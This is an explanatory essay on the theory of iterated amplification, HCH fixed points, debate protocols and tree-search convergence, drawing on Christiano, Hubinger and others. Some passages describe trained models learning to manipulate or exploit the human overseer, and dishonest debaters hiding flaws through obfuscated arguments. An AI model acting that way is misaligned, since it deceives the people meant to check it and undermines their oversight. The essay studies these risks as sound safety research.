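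In Christiano's example, a person's brain holds a random function that assigns one bit to every string of zeros and ones. The only way to learn a string's bit is to present the string to the person at one digit per second. If amplification can take at most a day, no one can present a string longer than 86,400 digits. Let the lower part consist of the policies that someone could carry out knowing only the function's values up to that length. Amplifying such a policy uses calls to the policy and at most a day of the person's time. Those values are enough to simulate both, so the amplified policy is also in the lower part. No number of rounds therefore produces a policy that gives the right bits for strings of 86,401 digits, even though the person's brain held those bits from the start.

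How much this matters depends on what the function encodes. If the bits are noise, other noise would work as well. Christiano thinks missing knowledge of a person's values is tolerable too, because a basic understanding of people could be enough for a system to avoid terrible outcomes and stay under human control, and it could learn the details later. He worries more about missing knowledge of how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions, because a system without it may lose out to one that has it.

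In this essay, Christiano uses "optimal", in his own quotation marks, for the policy that repeated amplification defines in the limit. The procedure starts from a policy that does nothing and amplifies it repeatedly. Each result is an exponentially large computation that is simple to describe and calls only on the person and the person's tools. Under what he calls "simple ergodicity assumptions", the sequence converges to a fixed point Ω, which he says is very similar to HCH. He describes anything Ω cannot do as an unreachable policy, so his framework allows for better policies than the one he calls optimal.

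A commenter on the essay, rmoehn, objects that the definition of an obstruction seems circular. Christiano wants to use obstructions to ask whether people can sensibly define good behaviour for the policies in the upper part, but someone must already know what good behaviour is to draw the line between the parts. Whether the definition is actually circular depends on where the comparison ⪰ comes from. In Go, it comes from the results of games, and the definition works as it stands. The random function example requires even less, because people can see that a policy gives the right bit for one more string than the others without a general theory of good behaviour.

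If people compare policies by asking HCH, however, then HCH judges its own answers, and if it ranks itself first, the comparison can't reveal any obstruction above it. The definition is circular only in this case. Otherwise it presupposes a standard of comparison that the amplified judgement did not produce, and the scheme with people was supposed to do without such a standard. The commenter proposes to amplify until progress stops and to count whatever remains unreached as the upper part. The definition would still depend on the standard of comparison, because reachability is defined by the same comparison.

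Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that two policies can be hard to compare because each may be better in some situations. Christiano restates reachability as a chain in which each policy is "no better than" the amplification of the one before. For example, amplification might produce a policy that plays chess well but translates badly. A policy that translates well but plays chess badly is no better overall, so it would count as reached. Shah would instead require the amplified policy to be at least as good as the next one in the chain. Another commenter, Hoagy, suggests comparing policies by their average performance over the situations that people expect. This makes any two policies comparable, but it loses the guarantee for each situation that is part of the definition of an optimal policy.

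Chris_Leong adds that a policy that is less useful on its own may give better results when amplified. A model that gives short, confident answers may serve a user well, while one that hedges and lists its steps gives the person at the top more to check and combine. The definition of reachability allows the chain to pass through such a model, but the training loop only distils whatever amplification has just produced, so it may never arrive at a policy that is reachable in Christiano's sense. Exact lookahead by a single decision-maker avoids this problem, because raising the input values never lowers the output values.

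### More than one stable set of answers

HCH might also have several fixed points. Suppose H answers question A by asking a helper about question B and copying the reply, and answers B by copying a helper's reply about A. Another round changes nothing if both answers are "yes" or both are "no", so the equation f(Q) = H(Q, f) has two solutions, and which one the loop reaches depends on the model's starting answers. If the model starts with "yes" for A and "no" for B, the answers swap every round and the loop never converges.

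A small change removes the fixed point. If H copies the answer to B when asked A, but says the opposite of the answer to A when asked B, no pair of definite answers is consistent, and the loop runs through all four pairs in turn. More generally, if there are finitely many possible questions and answers and H always reacts to the same material in the same way, there are only finitely many complete tables of answers, so the sequence of tables must eventually stop at one table or cycle. Discounted lookahead rules out cycles because it shrinks the difference between any two tables, while copying leaves the difference unchanged.

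Cousin_it raised more troubling candidates in the comments on the HCH post. One is a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer, which would be stable for the same reason as "yes, yes". Christiano concedes in reply that if the queries are not well-founded, HCH is not uniquely defined even once H is specified, and there is a class of solutions. If one of them is bad, he says, people have to rule it out, and he "wouldn't count on a method magically finding the answer".

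Queries are well-founded if no chain of them can go on forever. Richard_Kennaway, another commenter, suggests ensuring this by letting H ask only questions that are smaller than the original in some well-ordered sense. Ought describes a more mechanical method, in which every question has a budget of calls and H decides how much of it each subquestion may use. If every subquestion must have a smaller budget than the question it serves, the answer is unique, by the same induction that solved the stone game. With a budget of 0, H answers alone, so there is only one answer. If the answers are unique for all budgets below b, H's answer with budget b depends only on things that are already settled, so it is also unique. The proof assumes that H always responds to the same material in the same way. The loop then matches this solution for budget b after b + 1 rounds from any starting point.

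The two copying questions show that this guarantees little. Suppose that H, answering alone, says "yes" to A and "no" to B. With a budget of 1, the answer to A is a copy of the unaided answer to B, so it is "no". With a budget of 2 it is "yes" again, and it keeps alternating as the budget grows, so the answers have no limit even though each budget has exactly one. The base case of the induction also differs from that of a game. An empty pile is a loss under the rules, whereas the answer to a question with no budget is whatever H happens to think. Kennaway similarly objects that asking smaller and smaller questions eventually returns the answer the unaided person would have reached, only faster.

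The lack of a unique endpoint also affects questions about human values, which makes it harder to dismiss as a puzzle about odd questions. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* argues that people's preferences are contradictory and incomplete, and that a person at the top of the tree will resolve the contradictions arbitrarily. Someone who cares about friendship but does not think to mention it at the decisive moment may end up with a system that ignores it. The essay describes the rounds as a random walk through possible minds, steered by imperfect local criteria, with no reason to expect it to end anywhere good. "Random walk" is too strong if imitation is exact, because H then determines every step. It fits better when H selects among the model's proposals. In the essay's example, H runs several copies of the model and stops as soon as one presents a plan H likes. Distillation then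 favours models that quickly produce plans H likes, and after a few rounds the resulting model may be very good at manipulating H.

### Alignment at the optimum

Hubinger defends HCH with a narrower claim, which is about the difference between imitating a person and pleasing one. He calls a loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce, aligned at optimum if every model with the lowest possible loss is at least trying to do what people want. He then considers training a model X to minimise the difference between its own answer and the answer of a person consulting X. Averaged over questions, the loss is

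L(X) = average of d( X(Q), H(Q, X) ),

where d measures how far apart two answers are and is 0 when they agree. The lowest possible value is 0, if some model can attain it. A model attains it when X(Q) = H(Q, X) for every question, which is the equation that defines HCH. The optimum in Hubinger's phrase is therefore the lowest imitation loss, and it says nothing about whether any better answer exists. If H believes that 7 × 8 is 54, a model that answers 54 has a lower loss on that question than one that answers 56.

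Hubinger accepts this consequence. In reply to a question from Shah, he says that HCH still makes benign mistakes and that he wants a definition of alignment that does not count such mistakes against it. He argues that HCH is aligned because it consists of people. Others can reason about these people and their interactions, and the people can follow instructions not to do reckless things such as running arbitrary programs. Critics answer that human society also consists of people and often does what no sensible individual would choose. They also note that a tree instructed to answer only simple arithmetic questions would be trivially aligned, so calling HCH aligned means little without specifying a level of ability. Hubinger concedes that point, and says that HCH with real people and careful instructions is more likely to be uncompetitive than unaligned.

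His definition covers every model with the lowest loss, so multiple fixed points matter here too. In the copying example, "yes, yes" and "no, no" both have a loss of 0. If a universal answer that brainwashes its readers exists, a model that always gives it also has a loss of 0, so the loss function is not aligned at optimum. Supporting the claim requires well-founded queries or another argument that no bad solution exists.

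Hubinger does not extend the claim to training on approval, where the model learns to give answers that a person, helped by the model, rates highly. The tree then alternates between people and models trained for their approval, and he thinks it very likely that such models could exploit the people's weaknesses. Christiano expects max-HCH, a scheme of this type, to match the ability of the underlying learner, but he expects less of HCHᴾ, which uses imitation. If both are right, imitation has an endpoint that is easier to trust but is more likely to waste some of the underlying system's ability.

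## The objection that the limit describes systems nobody can build

Hubinger's defence of HCH covers only models that reach the lowest possible imitation loss. For some kinds of question, reaching that loss may take more computation than any machine could supply. In that case, a proof that the endpoint is safe would not apply to the models people train. Complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much time and memory a computer needs to solve them, makes this objection precise.

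### The classes that each scheme can access

A yes-or-no problem is in P if some program always answers it within a number of steps that is polynomial in n, the length of the question, such as n² or n³. It is in PSPACE if some program answers it with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. It is in EXP if some program answers it in an exponential number of steps, such as 2ⁿ. EXP contains PSPACE, which contains P. A version of chess played on boards of any size is in EXP, but no program can decide in polynomial time who wins from every position.

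In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger (2020) compares training schemes by the hardest complexity class they can reach. He models the person H as a polynomial-time program, puts no limit on the power of the model M, and lets H consult M during training. A proposal "accesses" a class if, for every problem in it, H has a polynomial-time strategy under which any model that is optimal for the training loss answers every case correctly. H needs to know only that the model is optimal, and need not be able to check its answers. One commenter describes this as reducing trust in the model to trust that it has reached the optimal equilibrium.

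Plain imitation of H accesses P, since a perfect copy can do only what H can do. Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, accesses PSPACE. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a human judge picks the winner. If each of 50 moves offers two options, there are about 10¹⁵ possible debates, but the judge reads only one. When both debaters play perfectly, the side with a winning strategy in the whole tree of possible debates wins, and determining which side has one can be as hard as any problem in PSPACE. Without perfect play, if H must be able to verify the answer, debate reaches only NP, the class of problems in which every "yes" has a short proof.

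Amplification with ordinary HCH, in which people exchange messages of limited length, accesses EXP. Hubinger first proved only that it accesses PSPACE. A commenter then sketched the stronger proof, and Hubinger replied that he was already preparing one. If messages can also contain pointers to stored text of any length, amplification accesses every yes-or-no problem a computer can solve. These results are lower bounds, so a scheme may also be able to solve problems outside its listed class.

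### Asking about one memory cell

The EXP proof shows where the hidden computational demand arises. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads one memory cell at each step, may rewrite it, and moves to a neighbouring cell. Suppose it runs for T steps, where T can be as large as 2ⁿ. In Hubinger's first proof, H receives the machine's whole memory as part of the question, carries out one step and passes the result on. The memory has to fit into a question of polynomial length, so this method can only handle problems in PSPACE.

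In the stronger proof, H answers questions about what a single cell x contains at step t and whether the machine is reading it then. Numbers as large as 2ⁿ take only about n binary digits to write, so each question is short. H asks about cells x − 1, x and x + 1 at step t − 1 and applies the machine's rule to the three replies. At step 0, H looks the cell up in the original input. By induction on t, a model with no imitation error answers every such question correctly, including the one about the machine's final result.

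That result can depend on three cells one step earlier, five cells two steps earlier, and so on back to 2T + 1 cells at the start, for a total of (T + 1)² questions. For T = 20, that is 441 questions, but a tree of people with no shared record would ask them repeatedly and need about 3.5 billion people at the bottom. Distillation avoids this repetition by giving each question one answer.

But T can be exponential. With T = 2⁵⁰, each question fits in about 100 bits, but the model has to answer roughly 10³⁰ questions correctly. Each round of the loop adds only one step of the machine's run, so at one round per second the loop would take about 36 million years.

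Hubinger's definition leaves out these resource requirements because it puts no limit on the model. They matter for representational sufficiency, because the model must either store an exponential number of answers or contain a shortcut for computing them. The time hierarchy theorem implies that some problems in EXP have no shortcut that runs in polynomial time. The theorem does not rule out shortcuts in neural networks, because a designer could use a different network for each length of question. It is not known whether networks of polynomial size could then solve every problem in EXP.

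### The argument from physical machines

A commenter on Hubinger's post uses these results to make an argument about safety. The commenter assumes that nobody can build a physical machine that solves problems outside P. HCH, debate and similar schemes would solve such problems at equilibrium, when the models are optimal under their training losses, so nobody can build a machine that implements the equilibrium policy. The commenter concludes that existing safety arguments for these schemes, which are about equilibrium policies, do not show that the policies people could actually train are safe.

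The first premise is too strong as stated. Another commenter points out that an ordinary computer can solve problems outside P, although large cases take far too long. Membership in P depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the question, which does not determine the number at any particular length. For a question of length n = 20, a program that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about one million, while one that takes n⁵ needs 3.2 million.

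How well the second premise is supported depends on the scheme. The argument about debate has to assume that PSPACE contains problems outside P, because nobody has proved it, as a comment in the thread acknowledges. The argument about amplification needs no such assumption, because the time hierarchy theorem separates EXP from P. In addition, "access" means only that H has some strategy that leads to these problems. If H instead uses the model only to add up long lists of numbers, the equilibrium policy may be easy to build.

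Rohin Shah objects that the commenter takes an analogy literally. Shah reads the polynomial-time program as a stand-in for a person of limited ability. The first premise would then be that nobody can build a machine that solves problems H cannot solve, which he finds much less plausible. He points out that he can solve a small logic puzzle of a type that is very hard in general, but cannot multiply a trillion numbers, a task that is in P. The commenter replies that P is meant literally, and that AI may offer at most a polynomial speed-up over people. Shah answers that if people can solve everything in P and machines can solve nothing outside it, machines can never solve a problem that people can't, so one of those premises should be rejected.

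Shah still sees some value in results about optimal models. He trusts a reinforcement learning algorithm more if it provably converges under ideal conditions, even though those conditions never hold in practice. He finds the debate proof more informative than the proofs for HCH, because it works by narrowing down a disagreement, which is also how debate might encourage honesty in practice. The proofs for HCH have people simulate a computer, and he does not expect any of these schemes to work that way.

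Hubinger describes the proofs as "something like analogies" that help compare how powerful the proposals are in theory. He accepts the gist of the objection, that arguments about the equilibrium policy may not carry over to real models. He thinks this means people need to find guarantees that hold even away from equilibrium, but he does not see it as necessarily bad news for the schemes.

The objection is less serious for games. Nobody can build an efficient program that plays generalised chess perfectly on boards of every size, but a program's results on the ordinary board show how strong it is there. Without such results, the case for a scheme's safety depends more on the argument about the limit.

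### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The theorem assumes unlimited players. With weaker players, recursive debate can run into obfuscated arguments, a problem Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020. In recursive debate, one debater splits a claim into subclaims, the other picks one to dispute, and they continue until the judge can check what remains.

Suppose that N is the product of two 300-digit primes, which neither debater knows. Debater A claims that N is prime because it has no divisor between 2 and its square root. A splits this range into ten parts and claims that none of them contains a divisor. Debater B can run a test that shows N is not prime without revealing its factors, so B knows that one of the ten subclaims is false. B has to pick out the false one, A then splits that part into ten again, and this repeats about 300 times. Picking correctly each time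 amounts to factoring N, which is beyond any known method on today's computers. If B picks wrongly once, the judge ends up checking a true statement and A wins.

An unlimited B would factor N, so the theorem about debate still holds. With limited debaters, the judge sees much the same exchange whether N is prime or not. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) say in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that many recursive schemes are vulnerable to this problem. They note that it emerged unprompted in Barnes's experiments, and take this as a sign that debates may tend to drift towards obfuscation in some settings.

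### Debate with limited players

One remedy is to give up recursion. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes a protocol in which an honest debater needs only polynomial time to win, with high probability, against an opponent with unlimited computation. The judge consults human judgement only a few times, ideally a constant number. One debater, A, writes out the whole argument in advance, the other, B, points to a wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. In the example, A cannot write out an exponential number of trial divisions. A could write out a short primality test, but B can run the same test and point to the step A got wrong.

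Human judgement can vary from one occasion to the next, so the protocol also allows steps with random outcomes. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) explains that A then states a probability for each successive bit of the computation's record, and B can stop the debate to challenge one of these probabilities. Human judgement helps the verifier settle the challenge. If B never objects, A wins.

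A debater must write down everything a person would need to judge the argument, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a significant sacrifice. A model defending a large change to a program would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance. Recursive debate would require details only about the disputed piece.

In their own protocol, A, the prover, still splits the claim into subclaims, but B, the estimator, only assigns a probability to each one. A then chooses a subclaim and asserts that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. In the example, B can give each of the ten ranges a 90% chance of containing no divisor. A could pick a range at random, say that 90% is too low, and be right nine times out of ten, but the estimate already allows for that. Since A doesn't know where the divisor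 is either, A gains nothing on average, and B wins without finding the flaw.

An honest prover can win only with a stable argument, one in which small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have little effect on the main claim. An argument that needs 1,000 subclaims all to be true is unstable. Even if each has a 99.9% chance of being true, the chance that all are true could be anywhere from 0 to 99.9%, depending on how the errors are related. If N were prime, the argument from ten ranges would be correct but unstable, and an honest prover would need to find a different one. Where no efficient stable argument exists, the protocol rejects a true claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish true claims from false ones when the arguments are unstable. Even then, an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover.

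The proof of this guarantee constructs B by repeatedly playing a given prover against itself, so B's strategy depends on that prover and requires somewhat more computation than the prover uses. The guarantee also concerns the average over a distribution of questions, so it allows errors on a small share of them. The first version of the main theorem contained an error because it defined stability by conditional probabilities, the chance of one subclaim given others. The corrected version of July 2026 uses the probability of each subclaim on its own.

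*Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that predates the correction, identifies two further difficulties. The proof that a suitable estimator exists relies on an exponential-time algorithm, and AISI suspects that this is unavoidable. An estimator that takes little compute to run could then take a great deal to find, which would bring back a form of the original objection. AISI also expects most practical computations to contain at least one unstable point. For example, if a debater misinterprets the problem at the start, no amount of later evidence will help. The theorems assume that both players already know the answers at such points.

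### Arguments that can survive a few mistakes

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) addresses two of these weaknesses for the same class of problems. In its protocol, A splits a claim into subclaims and states which are true. B then either picks one subclaim for further debate or shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes in the subclaims, in which case A loses.

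Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and A asserts that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so A has misdescribed at least 17 of the 66. B can check one of the 66 at random and will expose a false statement about a quarter of the time. If A instead asserts that exactly 50 papers support the claim, a single false statement could be decisive, and a random check might find it only one time in 50. The protocol therefore lets B reject an argument that one error could overturn.

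Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity by a number ρ, the fractional block sensitivity. If A's claim in a round is false, B can choose a subclaim at random in a way that has at least a 1/ρ chance of landing on a false one. With two-thirds support among the papers, ρ is 4. If the debate goes through d levels, B catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. For ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 repetitions give B a 99% chance of catching A at least once. With 99 subclaims under each claim, checking the whole tree would involve about 9.5 billion statements at the bottom level.

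Honesty is a dominant strategy in this protocol, meaning that an honest debater does best by following the rules correctly, whatever the opponent does. The guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. This meets part of Hubinger's demand for guarantees away from equilibrium, because the honest side can still win when training has left its opponent far from optimal play. But the honest debater must still carry out the strategy correctly, and the theorem does not help a debater who is right but cannot find a correct and sufficiently robust way to divide the claim.

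A single prover may be enough if the computation tolerates errors. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) describes a protocol for computations that rely on many human judgements but would give the same result if a small fraction ε of them were wrong. The prover fixes a list of questions and answers with a cryptographic hash, so it cannot change them later, and proves that the computation accepts when it uses those answers. It then reveals a number of entries proportional to 1/ε for checking. If ε is 1% and more than 1% of the entries are wrong, a check of 500 random entries has less than a 1% chance of finding no errors. This version is sound only against provers limited to polynomial time, so here the limit on the prover's computation protects the judge. Li and colleagues note that the computation has to be fixed at the start, whereas a debater in their protocol can choose how to split each claim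 as the debate proceeds.

They also prove that if the best available way of splitting a claim has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box needs on the order of ρᵈ queries to find a flawed subclaim. Their protocol is close to this minimum, so solving a wider class of problems would require assumptions about how human judgement works, beyond the answers it returns. All these protocols treat people's answers as the standard of truth. If people consistently make the same mistake, a debater may be able to steer the argument towards it, and AISI lists preventing this as an open problem.

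## How much search the amplification step needs

In a game like Go, amplification is limited by how much search the program can do. The proof that the loop reaches optimal play assumes an amplification step that always finds the best action given the current values, but AlphaGo Zero stops after 1,600 simulations. Some forms of tree search provably find the best move if they run long enough. Even on some very simple problems, though, this can take more simulations than any computer could run, and training a network on the results of a shorter search can make the shorter search's mistake permanent.

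### What more simulations guarantee

Most of the theory concerns UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), the search that Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, introduced. At each position s in the tree, UCT takes the action a with the highest

Q(s, a) + C · √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) ).

As in AlphaGo Zero's search, Q(s, a) is the average result of taking a from s, and N(s, a) and N(s) are visit counts. The constant C sets how strongly the search favours actions it has seldom tried. AlphaZero's rule has the same first term but a different bonus:

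Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

The network's probability P(s, a) is known as the prior.

Under UCT an untried action has an infinite bonus, so the search tries every action at a position once before it repeats any. Under AlphaZero's rule the bonus of an untried action is c · P(s, a) · √N(s), so an action with a small prior can go untried for a long time. AlphaZero's bonus for an action also grows much faster than UCT's while the search tries other actions. For an action with 10 visits, with C = √2 and c · P = 2, increasing N(s) from 1,600 to a million raises UCT's bonus from 1.2 to 1.7 and AlphaZero's from 7 to 182. Both bonuses grow without limit, so neither search permanently stops trying an action, unless AlphaZero's prior for it is zero.

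Kocsis and Szepesvári state that, in problems that end within a fixed number of steps, the probability that UCT recommends a wrong first action falls to zero as the number of simulations grows. Their proof works backward from the last decision, where each action's results come from a fixed distribution and an earlier theorem about choosing between slot machines shows that the search concentrates on the best action. One decision earlier, the distribution of results shifts because the search below is still changing its choices, so they also have to prove that the average results converge.

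Shah, Xie and Xu (2022), in *Nonasymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found a gap in the proof at this point. The proof needs the averages to settle exponentially fast, but the lemma it uses to show this requires a kind of independence the simulations do not have. The averages are unlikely to settle that fast even for ordinary slot machines. Shah, Xie and Xu prove convergence for a search whose bonus is proportional to N(s)^(1/4) / N(s, a)^(1/2), which they consider closer in form to AlphaGo Zero's bonus than to UCT's.

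By their bound, if the values at the edge of the search tree are wrong by at most ε, then the estimated value of the starting position after n simulations is off by at most δ · ε plus a term that shrinks like 1/√n, where δ is below 1 and depends on the depth of the tree. Extra simulations reduce only the second term. Reducing the first requires better values at the edge, which further rounds of training are supposed to supply.

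Later work extends the polynomial bonus to more kinds of problems. *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2024) and *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (2025) deal with actions whose outcomes are random. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) deals with a decision-maker who also cares about risk. In September 2026, *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* proved convergence for continuous problems, and *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* proved it for a search called Robust-Power-UCT. None of these theorems covers AlphaZero's own rule with a learned prior.

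In practice UCT can converge fairly quickly. Kocsis and Szepesvári tested it on random game trees with B moves at each position and D moves in a game, with B up to 8 and D up to 20. The number of simulations it needed grew roughly in proportion to B^(D/2), whereas the number of complete lines of play grows like B^D. Alpha-beta search, the classical exact method, scales about as well as UCT did. Even so, with 30 moves at each position and ten moves in a game, B^(D/2) is about 24 million.

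### A chain of tempting exits

Results on random trees are a poor guide to the worst case. In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, Coquelin and Munos (2007) constructed a problem, the D-chain, on which UCT does extremely badly. A player makes up to D decisions and can stay or leave at each one. In the version analysed in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024), leaving after d stays gives a reward of 1 − (d + 1)/D, and staying all D times gives 1. If D is 20, leaving at once gives 0.95, leaving after one stay gives 0.90, and leaving at the last decision gives 0. The best plan is to stay every time, but until a simulation does that, the rewards it finds get lower with each extra stay.

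Orseau and Munos ask how many simulations AlphaZero's rule needs before one of them reaches the end. That simulation has to choose "stay" at every decision. At any one of them, let M be the number of earlier simulations through the position, of which m stayed and m′ left. Leaving pays at least 1/D more than the average result from staying, because no simulation has yet found anything beyond this point better than the next exit. For "stay" to have the higher score, its bonus must make up the difference:

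c · P · √M / (m + 1) ≥ c · P · √M / (m′ + 1) + 1/D.

Suppose that c is 4, D is 20 and the network gives both actions a prior of ½, so that c · P is 2. Dropping the first term on the right leaves √M ≥ (m + 1)/40, and therefore

M ≥ (m + 1)² / 1,600.

Since m also counts the visits to the next decision along the chain, each step back towards the start roughly squares the number of visits needed and divides it by 1,600. While the counts are small, the squaring has little effect, but they still at least double, because "stay" can only have the larger bonus if it has fewer visits than "leave". The table applies the full inequality, working back from the last decision. The search needs two visits there, one to add the position to the tree and one to try leaving.

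| Stays before this decision | Fewest simulations through it before one reaches the end |
|---|---|
| 19 | 2 |
| 16 | 31 |
| 13 | 333 |
| 12 | 807 |
| 11 | 2,222 |
| 10 | about 8,100 |
| 9 | about 58,000 |
| 8 | about 2.2 million |
| 7 | about 3 billion |

Orseau and Munos state that the first decision needs at least 2^2048 simulations, or about 10^616. The simplified formula in their paper yields only 2^256 for these settings, but continuing the table to the top gives more than 10^800, so their minimum holds.

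They also analyse a "polynomial" version of UCT, whose bonus has the same form as the one in the repaired convergence proof, N(s)^(1/4) / N(s, a)^(1/2). At depth 25 they give a minimum of 2^1024 simulations, whereas examining every line of a two-choice tree of that depth takes 2^25 steps, about 34 million. The simplified formula again gives a much lower figure, 65,536, which is less than exhaustive search needs, but the full inequality puts the minimum above 10^800 here too. UCT's original logarithmic bonus requires even more simulations, because each step back along the chain then raises the count exponentially instead of squaring it.

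This is consistent with the convergence theorem, because an error that shrinks like 1/√n can have an enormous constant factor, which depends on the depth of the tree. Some recent searches replace the average in Q with a power mean, which gives better results more weight. That wouldn't help here, because the argument uses only the fact that the estimate for staying cannot exceed the best result seen so far.

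Coquelin and Munos originally claimed a minimum of 10^156,837 for polynomial UCT at depth 20. Their proof divides by a power of D at each level. Because of repeated squaring, the exponents should add up as 1 + 2 + 4 and so on, but the proof adds them as 1 + 2 + 3. The corrected minimum is much smaller, but the search is still infeasible.

The result for AlphaZero's rule depends on some unfavourable conditions. The prior is uniform, so it does not favour staying in the chain, and there is no trained value estimate to guide the search. The search must also keep returning to lines it has already finished. If it excluded each exit after one visit, it would reach the end of a 20-step chain after 21 lines. Orseau and Munos point out that their bound does not apply to algorithms that exclude finished lines, and suggest replacing those lines with endless subtrees so that a search cannot exclude them.

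The loss in reward is also small. A player who leaves at once gets 0.95 instead of 1, and in general the loss is 1/D. The D-chain is therefore evidence against the claim that a feasible amount of search leads to optimal play, but not against the claim that it leads to nearly optimal play.

Safer searches exist, but each has a drawback. Coquelin and Munos prove a much better worst-case bound for a version of UCT whose bonus grows exponentially with the number of decisions left. But this version would split its early simulations almost evenly between two branches even if one contained only rewards of 0 and the other only rewards of 1. Another method treats each complete line as a separate option, and its bound grows like 2^D. Their preferred algorithm assumes that results within a branch differ by no more than a known amount, so a few samples can be enough to discard the whole branch. The D-chain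 is hard because a single line with a reward of 1 lies at the end of a branch that otherwise looks steadily worse.

### Whether distillation rescues the search

AlphaZero can solve the chain over many rounds of training instead of in one search, because each round builds on the policy learned in the previous one. This works if lookahead is exact at every position. Suppose the initial policy always leaves. In the first round, lookahead at the last decision shows that staying yields 1 instead of 0. In the second round, it shows that staying is also better at the decision before, and after 20 rounds the policy stays everywhere. Each round compares two actions at 20 positions, so the 20 rounds take 800 evaluations in all.

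This works because every round updates every position, while AlphaZero learns mainly about positions that its games reach. Suppose each game begins at the first decision, the search runs 1,600 simulations with c = 4, and the network copies the search's visit shares exactly. Suppose also that simulations choosing to stay return 0.90 on average, the most they can return without reaching the end. If the two actions start with equal priors, their scores balance when about 38% of the simulations stay and 62% leave.

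Training then sets the prior for staying to 38%. This shrinks the bonus for staying, so only 28% of the simulations stay in the second round and 20% in the third, and after that the share falls by 30% or more each round. By round 13 the prior is about 0.4%. AlphaZero's rule counts the value of an untried action as zero, so with a prior this small the search never tries staying. The training target for staying is then exactly zero, which makes its bonus zero in every later round, however many simulations the search runs. The loop has reached a fixed point where the player always leaves at once.

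A real network never outputs a probability of exactly zero, but at a prior of 0.1%, the search would still need about 58,000 simulations before it first tried staying.

The loop can still escape if the values of late positions improve before the prior makes those positions too unlikely to reach. According to the table, a search that begins after 12 stays might reach the end within 1,600 simulations, while one that begins after 11 cannot. If the player stays with a probability of 38% at each decision, about one game in 100,000 reaches 12 stays. A program that plays millions of games in the first round would therefore probably find the reward, and the reward's value could then spread back along the chain as it does under exact lookahead. By the third round, the probability of staying is 20%, and about one game in 240 million gets that far.

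AlphaZero adds noise to the prior at the root of each search, which keeps every move available. If the noise replaces a quarter of the prior with an even split, the probability of staying settles near 19% instead of zero. The search still favours leaving, and only about one game in 450 million gets past 12 stays.

Changing where games start helps more. Trudeau and Bowling tested a version of the method in which the archive of starting positions includes positions that the search examined but no game reached. On the chain, a search with 1,600 simulations can examine positions at most eight stays ahead. A game that stays four times can therefore add the position after 12 stays to the archive, and about one in 50 games does stay four times in the first round. A later game that starts from that position has a chance of finding the reward.

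*Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) contains a theorem that explains why a better search of the early positions would not be enough. Suppose one round can change the policy only in a set of situations S, and play never returns to S after leaving it. The best possible improvement is then to play optimally within S, valuing each exit from S under the current policy. For example, let S be the first eight decisions of the chain, and let the current policy always leave. A player who stays eight times then leaves with 0.55, so even a perfect search of S selects leaving immediately for 0.95. The search can select staying only if it reaches the end of the chain or receives better values for the positions beyond its horizon.

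### Moves the search never tries

A loop can also get stuck after a single move if the search has fewer simulations than there are legal moves. Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, give an example with three moves, worth 0, 0 and 1, to which the network gives probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Sampling a move from these probabilities earns 0.2 on average. If a search uses its two simulations on the two most probable moves, it finds that both are worth 0. Playing either earns nothing, so amplification has made the policy worse.

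Under AlphaZero's rule without the noise, the search visits the same two moves, because after one visit to the first move the second has the larger bonus. The visit shares are then 50%, 50% and 0%. If the network copies them exactly, the winning move has a prior of zero from then on, so one round has turned a policy with some chance of success into a fixed point with none. Noise at the root might bring the move back, but Danihelka and colleagues note that noise cannot guarantee improvement either, because it can make an already optimal policy worse.

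The problem shrinks when the search runs many simulations. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) shows that the share of visits AlphaZero's search gives each action approximates the solution to an optimisation problem that rewards high action values but limits how far the policy can move from the prior. The approximation is poor when the search is short.

The repair by Danihelka and colleagues changes how the search chooses which moves to examine. It draws a random number g(a) for each move from the Gumbel distribution and adds it to the logarithm of the move's prior. The move with the highest sum is then a random draw from the network's policy, and the n moves with the highest sums are n draws without repetition. The search evaluates these n moves and plays the one with the highest

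g(a) + log P(a) + σ(q(a)),

where q(a) is the value that the search found for the move and σ is any increasing function.

The guarantee follows from using the same random numbers twice. Without the σ(q(a)) term, the program would play the move with the highest g(a) + log P(a), which is equivalent to sampling from the network's policy. Adding σ(q(a)) can only switch the choice to a move whose value is at least as high, and the first choice is always among the n moves examined. So for every draw of the random numbers, and therefore also on average, the move played is at least as good as the one the network would have played. In the three-move example, two draws without repetition include the winning move 49% of the time, so the average result rises from 0.2 to 0.49 if σ gives enough weight to the values.

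The network also needs a training target for moves that the search did not examine. Danihelka and colleagues assign each of these moves the average value of the current policy, so that moves valued above the average gain probability and those below it lose probability. They prove that this target, too, is at least as good as the current policy.

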